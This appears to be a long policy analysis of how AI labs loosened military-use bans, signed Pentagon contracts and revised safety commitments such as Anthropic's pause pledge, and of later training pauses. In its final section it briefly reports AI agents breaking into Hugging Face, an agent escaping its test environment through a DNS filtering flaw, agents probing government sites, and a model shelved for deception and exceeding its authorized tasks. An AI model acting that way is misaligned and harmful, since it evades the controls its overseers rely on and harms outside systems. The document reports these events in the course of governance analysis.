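| Fit | Dropped the whole category; no known demand | Narrow exceptions; no known demand | Exception for US security users; no known demand | Dropped both flat bans; no known demand |
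| Resistance | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Comparators | Anthropic managed with exceptions | Other labs also loosened rules without known threats | Same as Anthropic | Had competed without the ban's protection since 2018 |
| Consistency | Clarity first, national security later | No known conflict | No known conflict | Main example did not need the change |
| Openness | Silent | Announced | Announced | Announced new principles but not the deletion |
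| Restoration | Narrower limits in 2026 | Exceptions later grew | No known return | No known return |

These signals suggest that all four labs acted by choice, most clearly OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and Meta were more open and changed less, but that is evidence of their candor and caution, not of whether they were threatened. Private threats remain possible, but a lab that had received one would have had good reason to mention it later, once the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made such threats a public issue.

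Competitive pressure explains somewhat more. Amazon and Microsoft never made a pledge like Google's, so Google had to compete for defense work against companies with no such limits. But that had been true since 2018, and Google kept its pledge for more than six years, so competition from these rivals cannot by itself explain why Google dropped it in 2025. By then the potential contracts were larger and, according to Fortune (2025), Silicon Valley's taboo against working with the Defense Department had disappeared. Each lab that relaxed its rules also made it less embarrassing for the next to do so.

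### What the labs agreed with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the contract documents, which were released through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", take part in simulated exercises, and give the Pentagon feedback on its strategy for adopting AI. All four were therefore willing to do substantial military work before any known threat against them.

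The Pentagon next wanted their models for GenAI.mil on "all lawful uses" terms. Google and xAI agreed and also removed some restrictions built into their models, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. It announced its agreement on 9 February 2026, 15 days before Hegseth met Amodei. It supplied the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which could still refuse some requests.

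Classified networks came last, and there the three companies' terms differ.

**xAI** had no known military ban to lift. In July 2025 it announced that it would bring its AI tools to "national security customers", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). By 23 February 2026 it had signed an agreement on the "all lawful use" standard, as a defense official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not comment and has not published the terms.

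OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War on 27 February, the day the government punished Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which announced three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions like those in social credit systems. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

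That wording would add little to existing law if the department could change its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the government to the rules as they stood when the contract was signed. However, the excerpt OpenAI published gives a version date only for a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's better safeguards are technical. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. Anthropic had firmer wording in its contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

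On 2 March OpenAI announced additional contract language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. The contract papers released since then include a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it.

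**Google** signed its Pentagon contract on 27 April, and its limits look weaker than OpenAI's. Transformer reports that the contract describes the AI as "not intended" for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans without proper human control, and says it "should not be used" for them. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not" imposes no enforceable duty. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses could undermine OpenAI's assurances.

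### Did the Pentagon threaten them too?

No public document or report shows the Pentagon threatening OpenAI, Google or xAI directly. Officials did insist that Google and OpenAI accept the "all lawful purposes" standard if they wanted classified work, which on its own is a customer's condition. But the government also punished Anthropic, and that could have served as an indirect threat to the other companies.

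| Signal | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and instrument | Condition of sale; implied threat possible | Condition of sale; implied threat more plausible | Condition of sale |
| Order of events | Accepted the clause for unclassified work before the ultimatum | Same, then signed for classified work two months after it | Signed for classified work before the ultimatum |
| Fit | Kept control of its safety filters | Agreed to adjust its filters on request | Terms unpublished |
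| Resistance | Reportedly rejected one clause and later gained another | Little visible | None known |
| Comparators | Anthropic refused the same standard | Anthropic refused; OpenAI appears to have firmer terms | Anthropic refused |
| Consistency | Shared Anthropic's red lines but accepted different wording | Managers reportedly told staff it would not give way | No public explanation |
| Openness | Published excerpts within a day | Staff learned from the press | A defense official confirmed the agreement |
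| Restoration | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | No known ban to restore |

xAI is the easiest of the three to judge. It accepted the standard early, had courted military customers, and has never complained of pressure.

OpenAI had more bargaining power than a frightened supplier would. On 23 February a source told Axios that the Pentagon might soon need to replace Claude and so had gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency". Defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. Four days later OpenAI had an agreement, and within another three days it had extra limits on surveillance. OpenAI also said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a company afraid of the same treatment might have avoided.

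A disputed document provides more evidence that OpenAI could negotiate. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the contract papers include a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the request came from a draft and that the department agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Unless OpenAI's account is wrong and it conceded more than it admits, a lab could refuse at least one Pentagon request that winter and still keep its contract.

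OpenAI said it signed mainly because it thought the military needed strong models and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. Altman later called the agreement "definitely rushed" and apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, after some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. His apology is more consistent with OpenAI taking an opportunity than with it giving in to a threat. Competition may also have contributed, since some OpenAI employees had worried about leaving the military market to xAI's Grok.

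The case that Google acted under pressure is stronger. By late April it knew what had happened to Anthropic, and that the courts had blocked only some of the penalties. Alexander Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. If they meant it, fear of the same punishment is an obvious explanation for the reversal. Transformer reported a similar account from an unnamed DeepMind researcher, but that researcher may have been Turner. Turner also concedes that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

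Other evidence suggests that Google needed little persuading. It had already accepted the clause for unclassified work and removed some restrictions from its models. Turner drafted a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner says they had not acted on it by the time Google signed. Google may have bargained without telling him. Even so, it got weaker terms than OpenAI appeared to have obtained two months earlier, and OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to everyone.

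Google was also able to turn down some military work on ethical grounds. On the day Google confirmed the classified deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, according to The Next Web. Google does not seem to have been punished for this. But leaving a contest is easier than refusing a clause that the Pentagon wants in every contract, so this does not prove that Google could have safely refused the clause.

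Anthropic's refusal shows that a large lab could hold out, but Google would have risked different things by refusing, because it has a large cloud business to protect and much more revenue from other sources. The War Department announced similar agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Oracle. Most of these had no comparable promise to break, so their agreements are little evidence of what it would take to make a reluctant company sign. But by May the agreements had given the Pentagon several suppliers, so it had less need of any one of them.

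OpenAI and xAI probably chose their agreements. Google probably chose to do classified work too, but the punishment of Anthropic may have affected how hard Google bargained or when it signed. Drafts of Google's contract from before 27 February would help settle this, because if they already contained the "should not" wording, the punishment did not produce it.

### The case for working with the military

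The labs have a respectable argument that they needed no excuse. Democracies need armed forces, and soldiers answer to elected governments in a way that software companies do not. OpenAI says it wants the people defending the United States to have the best tools. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google as "proud" to support national security. Albergotti adds that the military will probably decide how to use AI, since it will be held responsible for what it does with it.

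The old bans were also crude, and a lab has good reason to rewrite a rule if it concludes that the rule prohibits harmless or valuable work. Read literally, OpenAI's rule against "military and warfare" barred an army clerk from using ChatGPT to fill in forms, and it would also have blocked defensive cybersecurity work. The Intercept found that US military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT for such paperwork.

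But this argument supports replacing the old rules with better ones, and the new rules were often vaguer. OpenAI could have permitted cyber defense and kept the rest of its ban. Google could have allowed some weapons work while still ruling out autonomous weapons, but it instead promised to weigh benefits against risks. Outsiders cannot check that judgment without knowing what Google weighed.

Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. A contract that allows any lawful use would permit this unless it included a specific limit, as OpenAI's amended contract does. Whether the other labs share Anthropic's red lines, as they claim, therefore depends on the wording of contracts that the public has mostly not seen.

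Hassabis's point about widely available models has some merit, because one lab's refusal protects fewer people if other companies will supply the military anyway. In February 2026, however, Claude was the only such model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and officials expected it to be hard to replace. A refusal by several labs at once might have mattered a great deal that month. By May, when eight suppliers had signed up, it would have mattered much less, partly because OpenAI and Google had agreed.

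None of the labs publicly argued that it had no choice. OpenAI presented its agreement as a deliberate choice and said it had better safeguards than Anthropic's. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Hassabis came closest with the phrase "duty bound", but he was describing a moral obligation. Nolan, not Google, suggested that the company could point to the legal and business risks of refusing.

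A supplier has reasons not to accuse its largest potential customer of coercion, so the labs' silence does not prove that they felt free. But Google and OpenAI have defended their military work as right, so they would contradict themselves if they later claimed that the Pentagon forced them into it.

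## Did competition force Anthropic to drop its promise to pause?

Competition was one of Anthropic's real reasons for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, but it did not force the company to do so. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, had wanted it for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. The new policy also loosened more than the competition argument required.

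### How the exceptions grew

In the first version of the RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A footnote made an exception for an "extreme emergency", which would not have included an ordinary rival trying to win customers. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

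Version 2, from October 2024, had a much broader competitor exception (section 7.1.7). Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic promised to work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the rival also had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models.

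METR had recommended a similar clause in 2023, when it developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic. METR's version would have required a lab using the clause to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's pause commitment was already conditional well before the company dropped it, but the condition specifically required a rival to be at or near a threshold without adequate protection.

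In May 2025, Anthropic loosened a safeguard rather than its promise to pause. Days before a model release, and in the same month it first activated its ASL-3 security standard, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a reason based on how the harm would happen. Biological weapons become more likely when many people can use an unguarded model, and people are more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The main danger from AI that automates research is that the AI itself sabotages the company.

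Karnofsky has also said that some staff believed the standard required Anthropic to prevent theft even by technical employees with authorized access to a model's weights, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true. But Anthropic was supposed to wait if it ran out of time, and narrowing the standard allowed it to comply without waiting. Anthropic did not cite competition as a reason for this change, and no public evidence shows whether the release date influenced it.

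### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day of the Pentagon meeting. Anthropic removed several things:

- its general promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards;
- its own commitment to the next level of security, which would protect model weights against theft by governments and which it now recommends for the whole industry;
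- the duty to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher;
- radiological and nuclear weapons as risks covered by the policy, a change that GovAI notes Anthropic did not explain.

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. The rewritten policy therefore did not lower the protection on any model then in use, but it did change Anthropic's public commitments for more dangerous future models.

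The main additions were a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally. An outside expert must review a report if it covers extremely capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

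Anthropic also added an appendix on competitors, which contains what is left of the pause commitment. In it, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every close competitor can make a strong argument that that competitor's models are safe. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily a delay.

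The table compares what the two versions require when Anthropic is about to cross a threshold and its safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches the rivals |
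| A rival is at or near the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |
| The race is close and Anthropic does not know how careful its rivals are | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |

The argument from competition applies best to the third row, where a careless rival is about to overtake a careful lab. But Anthropic already had an exception for that case. The rewrite made more difference in the fourth row. Version 2 required Anthropic to pause unless it had evidence about a rival, while version 3.0 requires it to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and version 3.0 lets it continue when that happens.

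The new promises to delay also cover fewer dangers. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If a model falls short of that but could help a team of experts create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the threat. It does not promise to wait until its protections could stop such a team. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

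### Did later versions restore the promise?

Anthropic has updated the policy four times since February without restoring the old commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), released in April, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Staff and critics can see from this that pausing remains possible, but a lab can keep a promise to consider pausing without ever pausing. Anthropic said the addition clarified a freedom it already had.

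Version 3.1 also clarified the threshold for "highly capable" models. Some readers had thought it meant AI that doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic specified that AI must either double the pace of progress itself or be able to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling productivity, since twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. The promises to delay depend on this threshold, so they would take effect later than readers of version 3.0 might have assumed.

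Version 3.2 strengthened the trustees' role in outside reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 narrowed staff access to unredacted reports. It took effect in July and was still current in December, according to Anthropic's policy page. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the policy's recent changes under thresholds, dates, redactions and governance, and none of them renews the pause commitment.

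### Do Anthropic's reasons agree?

In its announcement, Anthropic blamed a combination of unclear tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

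Anthropic emphasized competition more in public. Its new policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, and Jared Kaplan told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Karnofsky gave the reasons in a different order. He had pushed for the change since February 2025 and said it was mainly a way to fix design flaws. He did not think the weak prospects for regulation were a recent discovery. He also said the danger from current models was not high, and that he had never favored a promise to pause even if rivals did not.

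Karnofsky's main evidence was the contrast between two safety levels. He thought ASL-3 had worked because its central goal was difficult but achievable. Many teams had to cooperate to build filters that resist jailbreaks, and he believed the policy made them do it. But staff understood ASL-4 to require protection against government hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the requirement did not apply soon.

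Karnofsky also said that staff assessing risk had a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds. If Anthropic declared that it had, Anthropic would have to slow down or stop, which would be a major setback for the company. He felt this pressure, though he did not think staff had made unreasonable judgments. His admission is unflattering to Anthropic, which makes it more credible than a general complaint about rigid rules. It also means that the old policy was beginning to constrain the company, as its designers had intended.

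These reasons fit together fairly well. Karnofsky considered the design bad largely because Anthropic might have to stop while its rivals continued. If every lab had to meet the same standard, protection against government hackers would still be slow and expensive, but it would not put Anthropic behind. Because the tests were unclear, a pause by Anthropic was less likely to persuade other labs to stop, and the political climate made it less likely that a government would force them to.

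Anthropic's announcement and Karnofsky's account differ over what had changed. The announcement describes hopes that went unmet over two and a half years, while Karnofsky describes a flaw that existed from the beginning and political news that was already old. He acknowledged that people at Anthropic had different accounts of what changed, depending on what they had thought the policy was for, and he considered both his own and the company's honest. But if his account is right, neither politics nor competition explains why Anthropic acted in February 2026 rather than at another time.

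The approaching thresholds explain the timing better. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not match an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, the company abolished that threshold. Doing so brought little immediate benefit, because Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk that covered much of what the old rule would have required. The higher thresholds mattered more. Karnofsky said the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and he wanted to change the policy well before then because a last-minute change would look worse.

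Anthropic's chief executive has since given reasons for not pausing that go beyond competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. A lab with no competitors could still cite the last two reasons. Amodei also argued for slowing down and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He published the essay nine months after version 3.0, so it is only indirect evidence of his motives in February.

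### Why replace the exception instead of using it?

Anthropic did not need to invoke its competitor exception in February 2026 because it maintained that its models had the safeguards the policy required, so it did not have to pause. The practical alternative was to keep the old policy until one of its models reached a threshold while a rival was acting carelessly.

Karnofsky considered this and did not think it would have been obviously wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one with achievable goals and another with standards they did not expect to meet. He also doubted that invoking the exception would alarm anyone, since the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous. Other labs might instead learn that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. In the meantime, the old thresholds would have kept distorting the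 company's judgment of its own models.

GovAI reached a similar conclusion by comparing three options. If Anthropic kept the pause commitment and honored it, it would fall behind and, by its own reasoning, lose its ability to do safety research. If it kept the commitment but used the exception, it would have an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures, although its initial reaction had been negative.

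The bad incentive in the second option also exists under version 3.0, which weakens this argument. Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. When it relies heavily on that claim, a Risk Report must now compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These checks are useful, but Anthropic could have attached them to the old exception and kept pausing as the default.

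Karnofsky would probably answer that the default itself was the problem, because the threat of a pause made it harder for staff to assess risk honestly. That may be true, but almost any rule with serious consequences gives people a reason to avoid triggering it. The usual remedy is to have someone else decide whether it has been triggered. Anthropic argued that suitable outside reviewers barely existed yet, and GovAI replied that Anthropic could have done more to help create them.

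### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic did not violate the written terms of the RSP. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it changed the pause commitment before any model triggered it. The dispute is about what Anthropic employees told people the policy meant.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has given the most detailed account. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". In the Greek myth, Odysseus had his crew tie him to a mast so that he could not give in to temptation. Habryka also recalled employees saying they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

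Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but some written evidence points the same way. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted them. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. That is a fair reading of his words, though someone deciding whether to trust the policy would have cared both what the conditions were and whether they would change.

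The best evidence for Habryka's complaint comes from Drake Thomas, another employee, who supported version 3.0. Thomas thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example, but he accepted that much of the first version's text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they proved to be. He said this showed poor judgment, including his own. Karnofsky, whom Habryka exempted from his complaint, also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

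It is harder to establish how much people relied on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were open to stricter ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the charge about voluntary rules because he understood the aim was to get them into law after companies had tried them. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of the promise.

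People may have a legitimate complaint when a company changes a policy, even if it reserved the right to do so. If a gym reserves the right to change its facilities but its staff tell new members that the pool will always stay open, those members can fairly complain when it closes, even if closing it is the right decision.

Habryka and Mowshowitz take roughly this view. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance, which he considered much better than quietly ignoring the policy later. He still thought Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. Neither argued that Anthropic should now pause merely because it once said it would.

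Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser rule is dishonorable. The merits can settle whether Anthropic should have changed the policy, but how much to trust its next promise depends on what happened to the last one. The fairest conclusion is that Anthropic followed its written rules but broke an assurance that many of its employees had given, though it reduced the harm by saying so before the assurance was needed.

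### Applying the eight signals

| Signal | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source and instrument | Anthropic cited rivals in general, and nobody is known to have threatened it over the policy | Competitive pressure at most, not coercion |
| Order of events | Staff discussed a similar policy in January 2025; the old thresholds were close by February 2026 | A long-planned change, made before the rule became costly |
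| Fit | Anthropic may proceed even if no rival has crossed a threshold | The change went beyond what competition required |
| Resistance | It supported regulation, but less than GovAI thought its own argument demanded | Weak evidence of reluctance |
| Comparators | Most published frameworks still had conditions for halting in December 2025 | Competition did not make every lab drop such wording |
| Consistency | The stated reasons fit together but differ on what had changed | Probably sincere, but incomplete on timing |
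| Openness | Anthropic announced and explained the change | It was ready to answer for the change |
| Restoration | No later version brought the commitment back | Little evidence, because rivals are still racing |

Two of these signals need qualification. The other labs' halting conditions may have survived only because no lab has had to follow them, so they are weak evidence that a lab can keep such a promise and remain competitive. A lab can also pause without a written commitment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports one such decision in November.

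The order of events is the most informative evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Thomas as saying that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff in January 2025, and that similar drafts had circulated for at least three months before its release. The discussion began well before the Pentagon dispute, so the dispute cannot have prompted it. It also began before Anthropic had activated ASL-3, which the company later said it had managed "at reasonable costs", so Anthropic was not abandoning a promise that had already damaged its business.

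Competition still explains part of the change. In the appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead or when all its close rivals are careful, which partly indicates what it would do without competitive pressure. If it means this, competition is why it no longer promises to stop alone. But Karnofsky himself expected those clauses to have little effect, good or bad, and regarded them mainly as a statement of intentions, so they are only modest evidence that competition drove the change.

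Competition explains much less about why Anthropic no longer has to pause when it does not know what its rivals are doing, or why its new promises to delay do not cover biological weapons. Anthropic could have widened its exception without making either change. Both changes reflect a preference for flexibility and a belief that the old standards could not be met.

The evidence therefore points to a choice, made partly because of competition that Anthropic expected to get worse. The company's reasons do not look like a pretext, because the people who gave them seem to have believed them and the competition was real. Anthropic did not quite say that competition left it no choice, which would have been false. The most useful further evidence would be the drafts from early 2025. If they kept pausing as the default and Anthropic removed it only after a rival cut its safeguards, competition would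 be more to blame. If they already contained the final rules, the company had settled on the change a year before it told the public.

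## Have labs kept costly commitments while rivals pressed ahead?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. By the end of November, OpenAI had nonetheless halted training of its newest models twice, and Anthropic had postponed training its next one. These decisions show that the pressure does not always prevent a lab from holding back while its rivals continue. A leading lab can evidently stop for a few weeks and remain competitive, but whether it could stop for many months is still unknown.

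### Safeguards that Anthropic had promised

The earliest case involved a safeguard rather than a delay. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that a new model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had already committed to doing this in its RSP. It acted alone and later called the costs reasonable.

Anthropic kept this promise despite competition, but the promise was not a severe test. Anthropic gave no figure for the cost, and it had narrowed the security standard days before the release. Some other companies adopted similar filters against biological weapons, which reduced any competitive disadvantage.

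### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It halted any work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as limits on network access and monitoring of every run in which the model acted as an agent. These steps followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI acted on a suspicion, since it did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September.

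OpenAI soon went further, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety by 18 August, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The company's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also linked the pause to that attack. The written framework therefore explains only part of OpenAI's restraint. The new monitoring also added about 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin.

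The August halt probably lasted only weeks, because OpenAI had at least one training run under way by 20 September. That day an agent exploited a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company then paused training and evaluation of its newest models but kept ChatGPT available. It also decided never to restart the affected run, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months.

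Abandoning a run costs more than pausing it, because the lab may have to repeat work it has already paid for. That month, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Customers would also dislike those faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

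### From endorsing a slower pace to slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival labs, publicly endorsed the essay within nine hours, but their endorsements committed them to very little. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei wrote that limiting the pace would require companies to coordinate, in some cases with government support.

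Altman did accept a possible cost, saying OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. But the labs also had something to gain. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not choose. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know they were really seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

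Eleven weeks later, Anthropic did slow down, delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had recently decided to require better alignment and better protection of its model weights before training the next generation. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to projects such as alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), but kept selling its existing ones.

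No known written commitment required this six-week delay. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, which covered roughly this kind of delay, and Amodei presented the higher standard as a new decision.

| Case | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Required in writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Possible help with chemical or biological weapons | No known delay | "Reasonable", with no figure | Yes |
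| OpenAI's August pause | Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face attack | Probably weeks | Lost training time; about 20% more computing for monitoring | In part |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent escaped its test environment | Not known | An abandoned training run | Not known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Shelved; successor released in November | A planned October release | Not known |
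| Four labs' statements, September | Amodei's essay, amid political pressure | No delay | Little or none | No |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | A new internal standard | At least six weeks | A later model; more than 100 staff moved | None known |

### How much does a six-week delay slow AI?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

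On this estimate, about 95% of the six-week (42-day) delay disappears, mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep using existing models to look for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

This estimate is a serious objection to the idea that the delay makes the world much safer by giving people more time. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. But the estimate does not measure the delay's possible security benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems, the new model will be harder to steal, even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

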